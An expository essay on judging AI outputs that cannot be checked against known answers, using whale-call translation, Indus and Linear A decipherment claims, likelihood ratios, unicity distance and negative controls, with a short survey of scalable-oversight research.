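# Evaluating AI outputs when no human can check the ground truth

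## What it means to test an answer nobody can look up

Testing an AI system usually means comparing its outputs with known answers. Engineers give a translation program sentences that a human has already translated, or give a medical model past cases with recorded diagnoses, and count the matches. AI systems now also answer questions that have no known answer to compare against, such as what an animal's call means, how to read an undeciphered inscription, or what causes a disease. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these answers needs another way to check whether it is right.

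Sperm whales exchange *codas*, short stereotyped sequences of clicks, when they socialise. Suppose a program translates a coda as "Mother, let's go for a dive soon." Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) invented this sentence in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* to show what a whale translator might one day produce. Deciphering codas is still a goal of the field, according to *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026). If a program did return that sentence, nobody could ask the whale whether it had meant that.

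Some 4,000 years ago, carvers of the Indus civilisation, in what is now Pakistan and northwest India, cut rows of tiny signs into stone seals that fit in a palm. An AI system might read one row as an official's name and title. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced in November 2026 that the AI assistant Claude had helped him read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. Nobody can look up the correct readings, because the carvers are dead, their language is unknown, and archaeologists have found no bilingual text like the Rosetta stone, which helped scholars read Egyptian hieroglyphs.

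In the last case, a model might read the literature on a liver disease and propose that an enzyme no specialist had suspected drives the scarring. Blocking the enzyme and watching the tissue would give strong evidence for or against the proposal, but nobody has done this yet.

All three lack *ground truth*, the correct answer against which an output would be scored if someone had it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) assume that, for the models they study, the truth is unknown but exists. That assumption seems safe for the liver but less safe for the seal. The Indus people left about 4,000 inscribed objects averaging fewer than five symbols each, by the count in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (2026), and scholars still dispute whether the symbols record speech or work more like coats of arms. If they are emblems, the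 question "how does this row read in Tamil?" has no correct answer, so every fluent reading of the row is wrong.

A milder version of the same worry applies to the whale, since a coda may have a use without having an English equivalent. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes experiments in which dogs responded appropriately to recorded words such as "outside", regardless of who pressed the button. Critics replied that the dogs' behaviour does not show what the words mean to them.

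### Lost, costly and cheap-to-check answers

We can never know what the carver intended, so the case for any reading has to rest on indirect evidence. A bilingual inscription might still turn up, but no amount of funding can guarantee one. Scholars might decipher the script without one, as Michael Ventris did with Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece.

By contrast, a laboratory can establish whether the liver mechanism is right, or mostly settle the question, with enough money and months of work. Forecasts can also be checked, by waiting. For claims like these, a cheap preliminary test is only needed to choose which of many proposals deserve the expensive experiment. We have to rely much more on a test of the seal reading, because no experiment can check the answer later.

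Whale calls fall somewhere between the seal and the liver. Researchers can play a recorded call to whales and watch what they do, which gives evidence about the call's effect but perhaps not about its full meaning. Besides the expense, Paradise and colleagues consider the ethical burden of disturbing wild animals. They cite a study in which male sperm whales broke off foraging dives when they heard killer whale calls.

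Some unknown answers are easy to check once somebody proposes them. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that in 2026 Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve, in six hours, a coded Napoleonic message from 1809 that had gone unsolved for two centuries. Finding the key to a cipher is the hard part. Anyone can then apply a proposed key to the message and see whether the result makes sense, whether the key came from a person, a machine or a lucky guess.

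*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a cleaner example from computer science, the question of whether any setting of hundreds of yes-or-no variables makes a long logical formula true. Finding such a setting may take an astronomically long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula, so an AI that answers "yes" can provide the setting as a certificate. A "no" comes with no such short certificate. The paper objects that much of the theory of supervising powerful AI assumes problems whose solutions can be certified in some way, whereas an AI's advantage over people probably lies more in having learned facts about the universe that people have not. The objection applies well to the claims about the whale, the seal and the liver, since all three concern facts about the world and none comes with a certificate.

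### Why people cannot simply grade the output

The usual way to evaluate a hard-to-score output is to ask knowledgeable people to grade it. This works when the graders know the answer or would recognise it on sight. It stops working for a *superhuman claim*, an AI output that the best human experts cannot confirm or refute by inspecting it. The term is a little misleading because it refers only to what experts can check, and the AI need not be especially capable. A program that matched whale codas to English sentences at random would produce superhuman claims, since no expert could tell whether the translations were right.

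Graders who cannot look up the answer fall back on judging whether the output sounds right. But a *hallucination*, fluent and plausible output that the input does not support, also sounds right. Paradise and colleagues illustrate this with a passage in Santali, a language of India for which little training data exists. They print three English versions, about the rosary and sacred text of the Sarna faith, a railway line in the city of Patna, and the childhood of adivasi (indigenous) children among wild animals, and ask which one is not a hallucination. A reader without Santali or a reference translation cannot tell, however closely they read the English. Santali has millions of speakers, so someone could eventually be found to check that passage, but nobody could check a translation of sperm whale communication this way.

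Expert graders can face the same problem. In chess, where programs have long outplayed every human, Fluri and colleagues point out that people can easily judge a program's play over a whole game by seeing who won, but cannot determine whether a single move was right. A grandmaster who marks down a strange move by a stronger engine may simply not understand it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists two conditions under which human supervision does not scale easily: the system works outside the reviewer's expertise, or it acts faster than a person can review its work.

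AI researchers study this problem under the name *scalable oversight*, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. The definitions collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) differ in emphasis. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to train a model well with limited human attention. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on limited human ability, where the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Adding graders can make up for a shortage of attention but not a shortage of ability, which is the problem in the whale, seal and liver examples.

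The best-known proposal is *debate*, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim while a person judges the arguments instead of the task itself. Other proposals break a hard task into pieces that a person can check. These ideas may yet work, but there is little evidence so far that they do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers it unclear whether they work on loosely defined research tasks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Debaters can point a judge to evidence the judge would have missed, but if the evidence about a coda's meaning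 does not exist yet, no protocol removes the need to collect it.

### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose, then, that a claim passes some indirect test. How much more should anyone believe it? Probability theory gives an exact answer:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are the odds before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the share of true claims that pass the test divided by the share of false claims that pass. It depends mostly on the second share, the *pass rate of wrong answers*.

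If 100 of 10,000 claims are true, each claim has a 1% prior probability of being true. A test that passes 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones will pass 90 true claims and 7,920 false ones. Although the test passes most true claims, a claim that passes is still only about 1% likely to be true. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, so passing the test moves the odds that a claim is true only from 1:99 to 1:88.

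If the test still passes 90% of the true claims but only 2% of the false ones, 90 true claims and 198 false ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 45, and a claim that passes is about 31% likely to be true. If the original test had instead passed every true claim, that probability would have risen only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

The next table holds the pass rate of true claims at 90% and varies the rest.

| False claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
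|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.3% | 33% |
| 2% | 45 | 31% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 90% | 99% |

People will disagree about the prior, but a low one seems fair for a script that scholars have failed to decipher for a century. The way an AI system generates claims can lower it further. If a model lists 500 rival mechanisms for a disease and at most one can be right, the average prior is at most 0.2%, and a test that passes 2% of false claims will pass about ten wrong mechanisms and at most one right one.

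Several tests together can make an unlikely claim probable when a single test cannot. Passing two tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 45, would raise a claim's probability from 1% to about 95%, provided that a false claim that passed one test still had only a 2% chance of passing the other. If the same false claims pass both tests, passing the second adds no evidence.

A failed test has its own likelihood ratio and can be much stronger evidence than a passed one. Fluri and colleagues look for sets of answers from one model that cannot all be true. Each contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, even though nobody knows which, but finding no contradictions proves very little.

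All this arithmetic requires knowing how often wrong answers pass, and usually nobody has measured that. Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, shows how badly intuition can misjudge it. A common argument for a decipherment is that most of the inscriptions break up into dictionary words once each sign is assigned a sound or letter. Raghavendra built a corpus of 3,000 artificial seal texts whose signs stand for things like deities, offices and commodities and have no sound values, so any reading as spoken words is false. A computer search for the best letter values still turned 83% of the texts into strings of English words, 88% into Sanskrit and 68% into Tamil.

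Letter values picked at random scored only 6.5% for English, so the dictionary test would look strict to someone who tried it on random readings. But people publish the best reading from a long search, and a search that rewards dictionary words will find them whether or not the signs record a language. The pass rate that matters is the rate among the wrong answers a method would really produce, which is much harder to estimate. Raghavendra says a calibrated argument would need the likelihood ratio but gives no value for it, because one artificial script proves that non-languages can pass without showing how often they do.

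The first question about any test is how many wrong answers would pass it. Several kinds of test are available. A *negative control* runs the method on material where no correct answer exists, and a *known-answer test* runs it on a similar problem whose answer is known but withheld. *Consistency checks* compare a model's answers with one another, and the *shuffle test* checks whether translated segments make more sense in their original order than rearranged. Other tests check a claim against *held-out evidence* that played no part in forming it, or against the result of an *intervention*, such as playing a call to an animal or blocking an enzyme. Investigators can also compare answers reached independently or, where a claim comes with its reasoning, check the steps one at a time.

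## How much material is needed to rule out wrong readings

A test can reject a wrong reading only if the text is long enough for that reading to fail somewhere. In a *simple substitution cipher*, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter throughout the message. Lin points out in *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (2024) that the coded message XYZ could mean CAT or DOG, and there is no way to tell which from the message alone. The cipher changes the letters but keeps the pattern of repeats, so a reader could mistake EYE for DID but never for TOO. A longer message has a more complicated pattern, and fewer English sentences fit it.

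In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how long a message must be before only one sensible reading remains. Cryptographers call this length the *unicity distance*:

**U = H(K) / D**

H(K), the entropy of the key, measures the decipherer's freedom as the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one key from all the possible ones. D, the redundancy of the language, measures how much each letter of text restricts that freedom when the reading has to make sense.

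For a substitution cipher in English, there are 26! ways to pair up the letters, about 4 × 10²⁶, so H(K) is about 88.4 bits. A letter picked at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because readers can often guess it (a *u* nearly always follows a *q*). The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy. Dividing 88.4 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters.

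The division works because a wrong key turns the message into something close to random letters. The chance that N random letters form sensible English is about 2 to the power −3.2N, so each extra letter divides the share of wrong keys that pass by about nine. With ten letters, only one wrong key in four billion passes, but there are so many keys that about 10¹⁷ wrong ones still pass. Many of these differ only in letters the message does not contain. At 28 letters the expected number of wrong keys that pass falls below one, and at 40 letters it is about one trillionth.

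These figures are rough. Lin treated the passages of six novels as the complete set of possible messages and found that, at 18 letters, more than 99% had no alternative reading. Some of the ten-letter gap between Lin's figure and Shannon's may be due to the small collection, although simple models of English letter sequences predicted Lin's results much better than Shannon's formula did.

The formula also leaves out the work of finding the key. A more capable AI may find a fitting key sooner, but that doesn't reduce the number of wrong keys that also fit. The AI can help rule those out only by bringing in outside knowledge, such as a better grasp of the language or of what the writers were likely to say.

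### When the decipherer has more freedom

The 28-letter figure assumes a decipherer who knows the language, knows that each sign is one letter and never corrects the spelling. Readers of ancient scripts can rarely assume any of this. The next table shows how the unicity distance changes as the choices multiply, with redundancy held at 3.2 bits per sign to keep the comparison simple. The 87 signs in the table are the phonetic signs of Linear B, by the University of Cambridge's count, and the 419 are the Indus signs counted in *Rerouting Connection* (2025).

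| What the decipherer may choose | Size of the key | Signs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A different letter for each of 26 signs | 88 bits | 28 |
| The same, in any of 100 known languages | 95 bits | 30 |
| A different syllable for each of 87 signs | 440 bits | 137 |
| Any of 26 letters for each of 419 signs | 1,970 bits | 615 |
| 26 letters, plus two possible spellings at every sign | 88 bits + 1 per sign | 40 |
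| 26 letters, plus eight possible spellings at every sign | 88 bits + 3 per sign | 440 |
| 26 letters, plus ten possible spellings at every sign | 88 bits + 3.3 per sign | No length is enough |

If a text could be in any of 100 documented languages, ruling out wrong readings takes only two more letters than if the language were known. A language with no known relative takes far more text, because the decipherer also has to propose the vocabulary and grammar, and every invented word is another free choice.

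The last three rows show why adjustable spelling makes wrong readings so hard to rule out. A decipherer settles the value of a sign once but can adjust the spelling at every sign, so this freedom grows as fast as the text does. If it amounts to *a* bits per sign, the formula becomes U = H(K)/(D − a), and once *a* reaches D, more text never helps. Sinha and Ashraf (2025), in *Data and Decipherment*, describe a manuscript one of them was sent to review, which switched between four modern languages of southern India to read the Indus inscriptions. Choosing among four languages at every word adds two bits of freedom per word.

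Signs that can stand for either words or sounds increase the material needed in two ways. If a sign may mean any of 10,000 words, fixing its value takes 13.3 bits, compared with 4.7 bits for 26 possible values. If the decipherer may also switch between word and sound from one occurrence to the next, each occurrence can add as much as one more bit. Some real scripts worked this way, so a decipherer cannot rule out such switching in advance.

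A complicated cipher can still have a provable solution if the text is long enough. The Zodiac Killer wrote a 340-character cipher that used several symbols for one letter, divided the message into sections and rearranged the order of the characters. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) cites an estimate by von zur Gathen that accounts for all these complications and puts the unicity distance at 152 characters at most. The message is more than twice that long, which is good evidence that the published solution is correct.

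### Linear A and the Indus seals

Elizabeth Barber made a similar argument about ancient scripts in her 1974 book *Archaeological Decipherment*, which gives a method for calculating how much text a provable decipherment needs for each type of script. In a comment reprinted as Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), Barber applied the method to Linear A, the undeciphered script of Bronze Age Crete. She concluded that scholars have only just about enough text if the language has a known relative, and not enough if it doesn't. With less text than the method requires, Barber adds, "one can neither prove NOR DISPROVE any purported decipherment". Her example is the Phaistos disc, a stamped clay disc from Crete that people have "deciphered" many times, once as a double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur.

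The surviving Linear A texts contain about 7,400 signs, which would fit on two sheets of paper according to Wikipedia's *Linear A*. That is about fifty times the 137 signs in the table, but the table assumes running prose in a language the decipherer already knows, so the comparison does not show that Barber's threshold is too strict. David Marjanović, commenting on Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026), notes that most Linear A documents are accounts, and that scholars can already assign probable sounds to most signs because they resemble those of Linear B. But scholars do not understand the language. A list of names and quantities is much harder to predict than prose, so it does much less to rule out a wrong vocabulary.

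Barber's "nor disprove" is slightly too strong if it includes evidence from outside the text. Sinha and Ashraf point out that scholars can date the earliest form of Sanskrit back only to about 1500 BCE, whereas the mature Indus civilisation ended around 1900 BCE. This is strong evidence against Sanskrit readings of the seals, however well the words fit.

The Indus inscriptions contain more signs in total than Linear A, but each text has only about five. The same key has to work for every text, so evidence accumulates across seals. That evidence is still weaker than the same number of signs in longer texts would provide, because much of a language's redundancy comes from context. The fifth word of a sentence is easier to guess than the first, and a seal is too short to provide much context.

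Rare signs make this worse. Of the 419 signs in *Rerouting Connection*, 219 appear fewer than five times and 113 appear only once. Even if each sign were just a letter, choosing its value would take 4.7 bits, and a single occurrence would supply only 3.2 bits of constraint, so a sign that appears once always adds more freedom than evidence. According to Sinha and Ashraf, estimates of the number of distinct signs range from 400 to 800, depending on which shapes count as variants of the same sign. A longer sign list requires a larger key for the same amount of text.

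The formula is easy to misuse here. Raghavendra mentions a self-published 2024 reading of the Indus inscriptions as Sanskrit that borrows a unicity-distance argument. The Indus corpus has more than 10,000 signs, and the table requires only 615 when 419 kinds of sign are read as letters, but that figure applies only if a reading has to be sensible English. A decipherer who accepts any string of dictionary words, and excuses the texts that will not split into words, imposes far less than 3.2 bits of constraint per sign and so needs more text. Raghavendra's artificial seal texts mostly yielded English words, even though they record no language and contain 13,717 signs of 419 kinds.

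### Whether the Indus signs record language at all

The calculation so far assumes that the signs encode a language. In 2004, Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the Indus signs do not. According to Raghavendra, they based their argument on how short the texts are and how rarely long sequences recur.

Rajesh Rao and colleagues gave the best-known reply in the journal *Science*. Their *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009) relies on *conditional entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the next sign is when the current one is known:

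**H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log p(y|x)**

Here p(x,y) is the share of neighbouring pairs in which sign y follows sign x, and p(y|x) is the chance that the sign after x is y. The result would be zero if each sign determined the next, and at its maximum if any sign could follow any other with equal chance. Languages fall in between, and Rao and colleagues found the Indus signs closer to languages than to the non-linguistic systems they compared.

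Many things besides languages also fall in between. In *Ancient Symbols and Computational Linguistics*, Sproat granted that the plot in the *Science* paper looks convincing, but asked what it means. According to Raghavendra, Sproat showed that signs drawn independently at random fall in the same range as languages if some signs are much more common than others. For example, four equally common signs drawn at random have a conditional entropy of 2 bits. If their frequencies are instead a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, although neither sequence has any grammar.

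Sproat later proposed a different measure, based on how many of the repeated signs within a text stand side by side. A ratio below 0.10 suggests language. Raghavendra reproduces a value of 0.575 for the Indus corpus, which puts it firmly among the non-linguistic systems, though Rao and colleagues disputed the test. Raghavendra's artificial texts score 0.646 on Sproat's measure and also fall in the language-like range for conditional entropy. Raghavendra designed them with the published statistics in mind, so the match shows only that these statistics cannot rule out the possibility that the Indus signs are emblems.

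Sinha and Ashraf still think writing is the simplest explanation for the inscriptions. They cite clusters of signs that recur inside longer texts, and a trading society that would have needed to keep accounts. The clusters are weak evidence, because Raghavendra's deities and their titles form clusters too. The argument from trade is better, but it comes from archaeology and bears on the prior odds that the inscriptions are writing. Sinha and Ashraf concede that it is probably impossible to prove the inscriptions are writing without deciphering them.

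Statistics can still help a decipherer in more modest ways. Researchers have used them to establish that most inscriptions run from right to left, and Sinha and Ashraf use them to argue that two similar-looking signs are variants of one. Each such merger shortens the sign list, so a reading has fewer free choices to justify. By contrast, according to National Geographic, the reading Raj announced in 2026 assumes that most signs stand for whole words, which leaves a very large number of free choices.

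### Translating with no example translations

Whale codas have no agreed list of signs, but a similar calculation applies to them. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when a computer could learn to translate from recordings alone. They define a correct translation as one that an imagined mermaid, fluent in both whale and English, would give. The computer starts with a family of candidate translators and keeps the one whose English output is most plausible overall. To judge plausibility, it needs a *prior*, which gives each English text a probability as something a whale might communicate. A language model could supply this prior.

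Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and translates each whale message into a different English text. They ignore how long the search would take and prove limits on the translation error in two simplified models of language.

In the "common nonsense" model, a share α of all English texts is impossible both for whales and under the prior. "I died 3 times tomorrow" is their example. The correct translator never produces nonsense, but a wrong one produces it with probability α each time it mistranslates, so enough messages will expose it. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates and all but one get every message wrong. If half of all texts are nonsense, about 17 messages are enough to eliminate the wrong ones, and if a tenth are, it takes about 110. For translators that are only partly wrong, the error of the one that survives is, up to a constant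 factor, at most

**log|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))**

where |Θ| is the number of candidates, m the number of recorded messages and |T| the number of different messages the animals have. The logarithm plays the part of Shannon's H(K), and α plays the part of redundancy.

Complexity helps because of the term min(m, |T|). If an animal has only twenty different messages, a wrong translator can be tested on at most twenty different messages, and recording the same calls for another decade adds no new tests. A richer communication system provides more tests, and the translator doesn't have to grow at the same rate.

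The second model gives the language some structure. Each sentence states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which, and the translator has to map words consistently. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with Welsh. *Siarc* occurs twice in one Welsh sentence, and the only English sentence with a repeated animal is "sharks eat sharks", so *siarc* probably means shark. *Eog* appears with *siarc* in another sentence, which points to salmon, and *bennog* must then be herring. In this model the error is at most about

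**log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)**

where r is the number of words in the source language, n the number in English, d the average number of facts linking each word to others, and α now the degree to which the two languages' facts agree. More recordings shrink the second part but not the first, because two words with the same links remain interchangeable however often they occur. Only more facts per word can separate them. Doubling the vocabulary doubles the number of words to match but roughly quadruples the number of possible sentences that can expose a mismatch.

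Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with vocabularies of up to ten words, where larger source vocabularies led to fewer errors. However, they generated the languages from the same models, so the results support the mathematics but don't show that whale communication fits those models, and nobody knows whether codas are complex enough for wrong readings to be ruled out.

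The weakest part is the prior. In an ordinary decipherment, scholars can guess that a seal bears a name or that a tablet counts sheep. For a whale, the prior has to come from what people have written. Goldwasser and colleagues found that the language model GPT-3 rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times as probable as "I just ate a giant squid". With the words "A sperm whale said:" in front, the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger one. The correction is sensible, but it relies on human knowledge of what whales eat, and whales may not communicate about food at all. If most of their messages concern something that people have never thought to describe, a good prior would still have to assign those messages a reasonable probability. Otherwise the correct translator can lose to a wrong one that makes whales sound the way people expect. The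 bound accounts for this through α², so if the agreement α falls from 1 to 0.1, each word needs a hundred times as many facts to keep the first part of the error the same.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a translator could improve the prior by writing its own background notes, for instance that sperm whales measure time in naps. A single fixed note adds only one free choice, so a large body of messages can still rule out wrong readings. A translator that could add a note whenever a translation sounded odd would keep gaining free choices, like the decipherer who corrects the spelling at every sign, and more messages might not rule out its wrong readings.

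Even a good prior cannot distinguish between two translators whose output is equally plausible. For example, a translator could swap "left" and "right" throughout, and few sentences would sound strange. Some mistakes show up over longer passages, as when a translator turns every "reef" into "ocean basin" and then has sea turtles living there. Three of the four authors later based the shuffle test on this kind of coherence. But Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the translations as a whole could match the prior closely and still be wrong. They describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

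## Running the method on scrambled or unrelated material

Many undeciphered texts are shorter than their unicity distance, so more than one reading will fit them. A decipherer can still find out how readily a method produces readings when there is nothing to read. A negative control measures this in four steps:

1. Freeze the whole method, including the word lists, the permitted spelling adjustments, the instructions to any AI model and the definition of a successful reading.
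2. Feed it material that cannot contain the claimed message, such as the same seals with their signs in random order.
3. Count the successes.
4. Compare that count with the count from the real texts.

If the method reads 80% of the real seals and 78% of the scrambled ones, the 80% is almost no evidence for the reading.

One scrambled copy might score unusually well or badly by luck, so researchers usually make many. If *b* out of *B* scrambled copies score at least as high as the real texts, the standard estimate of how often scrambled material would do so is

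**p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)**

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. If none of 19 scrambled copies matches the real score, p is 0.05, and if none of 1,000 does, p is about 0.001. This p is the rate at which wrong answers pass, but it covers only the kind that scrambling produces. A method could have a p of 0.001 against scrambled seals and still give a fluent reading in any language its user chose.

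A fair control repeats the whole search for sign values on each scrambled copy of the texts. Suppose a decipherer instead spends months finding the values that make the most sense of the real texts, then tries those same values on scrambled ones. The real texts will usually make more sense even if the values are wrong, because the values were chosen to fit them. Repeating the search was impractical when it took a scholar half a lifetime, but if an AI system did the work, repeating it twenty times would mostly take computing time.

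### What each control removes

Scrambling the signs within each text changes only their order, and keeps the text's length and the frequency of every sign. A method's results on scrambled texts therefore show how much of its success comes from short texts and common signs. Raghavendra tried this on the artificial seal texts, which record no language. The table gives the share of texts that split completely into dictionary words.

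| Texts and letter values | English | Sanskrit | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts, best values from a search | 83% | 88% | 68% |
| Signs scrambled within each text, same values | 72% | 86% | 47% |
| Signs drawn at random by frequency, same values | 68% | 86% | 39% |
| Original texts, random values | 6.5% | 5.8% | 9.5% |

The method keeps most of its success after scrambling, and nearly all of it for Sanskrit. The shortest texts partly explain why. One consists of a single sign, the emblem of an invented god, which the search counted as fully readable in English because it had given the sign the value *i*.

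The Tamil score drops by about 20 points when the signs are scrambled, far more than the Sanskrit score does. The drop occurs because Raghavendra kept the letter values that the search had fitted to the original order and didn't fit new ones to the scrambled order. The original order contains no real Tamil, though a hopeful decipherer could easily take the drop as evidence that it does.

A language swap keeps the texts but replaces the target language with one that the writers could not have used. It tests whether the method is flexible enough to find a reading in almost anything. The comparison is only fair if the substitute gets equal resources. Raghavendra's English word list had about 197,000 entries and the Tamil one about 51,000, which by itself gives English more chances to match. A decipherer who spends much longer improving the Tamil dictionary than the substitute's will probably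 find that Tamil fits better.

Permuting the labels shuffles which proposed meaning goes with which text or sign, without changing the texts or meanings themselves. The control is most useful when some meanings are much more common than others. Suppose a program guesses what whales were doing during each of 100 recorded calls, and they were feeding during 70 of them. If the program always answers "feeding", it will be right 70% of the time. Shuffling the activities among the recordings leaves that score at 70%, which shows that the program has learned nothing about the calls.

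Even this test can mislead if labels are shuffled across different days. Calls recorded on one afternoon share the same animals, the same boat noise and often the same activity, so a program could recognise the afternoon and predict the activity from that. It would do much better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones without having learned anything about what the calls mean. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling labels only among recordings from the same day, provided that the whales did more than one thing that day.

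None of these controls can establish that a set of signs records language. Testing that requires running the method on symbols that don't record language. *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* uses two computer programs to generate such symbols, one imitating heraldry and the other administrative codes. Each program produced 100 collections of texts, and the Indus inscriptions matched neither kind. About 33% of the Indus signs occur only once, compared with 10% in the imitation heraldry and 44% in the imitation codes.

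This is weaker evidence against emblems than it looks, because the imitation heraldry did not closely resemble real emblem systems either. Its common signs were less dominant than in most of the real systems used to tune it, including heraldic records and carved stones. A negative control is only as demanding as the most realistic wrong material built for it, so a mismatch with the Indus texts may only show that the imitation was poor.

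### The Indus reading of November 2026

Siva Raj posted his decipherment on X on 24 November 2026, along with a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed. According to National Geographic, he and his collaborators had begun by asking Claude to decipher the script. Claude replied that this was impossible without a Rosetta stone. Raj remembered that Linear B had been deciphered without one, asked how, and set out to imitate that method.

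The preprint treats most signs as whole words and assumes that many seals bear names and titles. It divides each seal into an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. The AI judged what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and looked for the matching word in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda (a group of languages of eastern and central India). Claude then assessed which of the three had proper names that best fitted the seals.

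As a negative control, Raj's team also scrambled the signs on the seals and tested each language again. They reasoned that if the scrambled seals could not be read, the pattern in the real ones was probably genuine. Raj reported that Tamil fitted best and that Sanskrit and Munda "fall short". His claim to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions is based on 150 deciphered signs, which according to the study make up 86% of the legible signs.

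Those last figures are weak evidence that the reading is correct. The 86% must refer to occurrences, since 150 is well under half of the different signs on any published list. In one standard collection that Raghavendra cites, just 69 Indus signs account for 80% of all occurrences. Anyone who assigned meanings to the 150 most common signs, right or wrong, would cover at least 86% of occurrences.

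Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that someone could game the system by choosing "picture-friendly" names. He ran Raj's code with Japanese, a language that nobody believes the Indus people spoke. He could read the same seal in Japanese, and he concluded that the script had not been cracked. National Geographic reports that others also said the code did not hold up in their tests.

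Japanese suits this kind of method well because many Japanese surnames combine words for things that are easy to draw. Yamada, for example, is "mountain" plus "rice field". A program that is free to decide what a sign depicts, and can then search a long list of names for one containing the word for it, will often find a match. Tamil has no special advantage unless its names fit the pictures much better than names from other languages.

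Even if the scrambled seals really did yield nothing, the method could still fail Garlapati's control. The signs on the seals have a real order, whatever they record. *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* reports that the uncertainty about the next sign is 3.23 bits in the real inscriptions and averages 4.61 bits after scrambling, and that none of 1,000 scrambled versions came as low as the real one. A method that expects an opener at one end and a closer at the other will do worse on scrambled signs, because openers now turn up in the middle. It would do worse by about the same amount whether it read the seals as Tamil or as Japanese. Scrambling therefore confirms that the signs have an order, which researchers already knew, but provides very little evidence about which language, if any, they record.

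An emblem system could pass the scrambling control for the same reason. Raghavendra's artificial seals, which don't encode a language, have nearly the layout that Raj describes. A text can begin with an opener, name a god and an office, list goods with tally marks and end with a closing emblem. Scrambling would destroy this pattern too.

Raj's comparison of Tamil with Sanskrit and Munda was already a small language swap. Tamil came first, but one of the three had to, and with only two substitutes the formula for p cannot give a value below 1/3. The model acting as judge may also have been biased. Many scholars have argued that the Indus language was an early relative of Tamil, and a model trained on their work could favour Tamil names even if the seals gave no evidence for them. A better test would use dozens of substitute languages with name lists of equal length, and would hide from the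 model which seals were real and which language the tester hoped would win.

Garlapati's Japanese reading of a seal proves that the method can produce a false reading, but it doesn't show how Tamil compares with unrelated languages. That requires measuring the share of all the seals that can be read in each language after equal effort. If 65% could be read in Tamil and between 20% and 30% in each of twenty unrelated languages, Tamil would still stand out. If the range for the unrelated languages were 55% to 70%, Raj's result would provide almost no evidence for Tamil. Japanese may also be unusually easy to fit to the seals, in which case Hungarian or Quechua would be a fairer test.

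The swap does not rule out that the Indus people spoke a relative of Tamil, since a method that finds readings in every language will also find them in the right one. If the Japanese result holds up across the seals, it removes the support the preprint seemed to give Tamil and leaves the question as open as it was before 24 November. Rajesh Rao, who co-wrote the 2009 entropy study, told National Geographic that researchers should not dismiss new methods out of hand but that the work needs "rigor and peer review".

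### How easily a Semitic root turns up in Linear A

The same problem arises with single words. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a blog post by an acquaintance of the engineer, describes Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist. He reads the script as an extinct Semitic language, a precursor of biblical Hebrew. The archaeological scholar Cyrus Gordon argued in 1957 that Linear A was Semitic, but he did not persuade many specialists.

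Di Mino used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming, to write software that searches the digitised inscriptions and tests hypotheses about them. His main claim concerns a formula that recurs in prayers at Cretan sanctuaries. Its first word, which takes different forms at five sites, contains the sign \*301, whose sound is unknown. If \*301 is *na*, the end of the word becomes *na-wa-ya*, which Di Mino connects with the Semitic root N-W-Y, "to dwell". He has proposed values for 40 signs and English translations for 408 words. As of June 2026, linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claims, which had not been accepted as a decipherment.

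Stuff South Africa's *Cracking the code* (2026) observes that every successful decipherment of an ancient language has needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known relative. Di Mino's anchor is Linear A's proposed relationship to Hebrew and other Semitic languages, which is also what he has to prove. His evidence is that Linear A words match Semitic ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many would match by chance.

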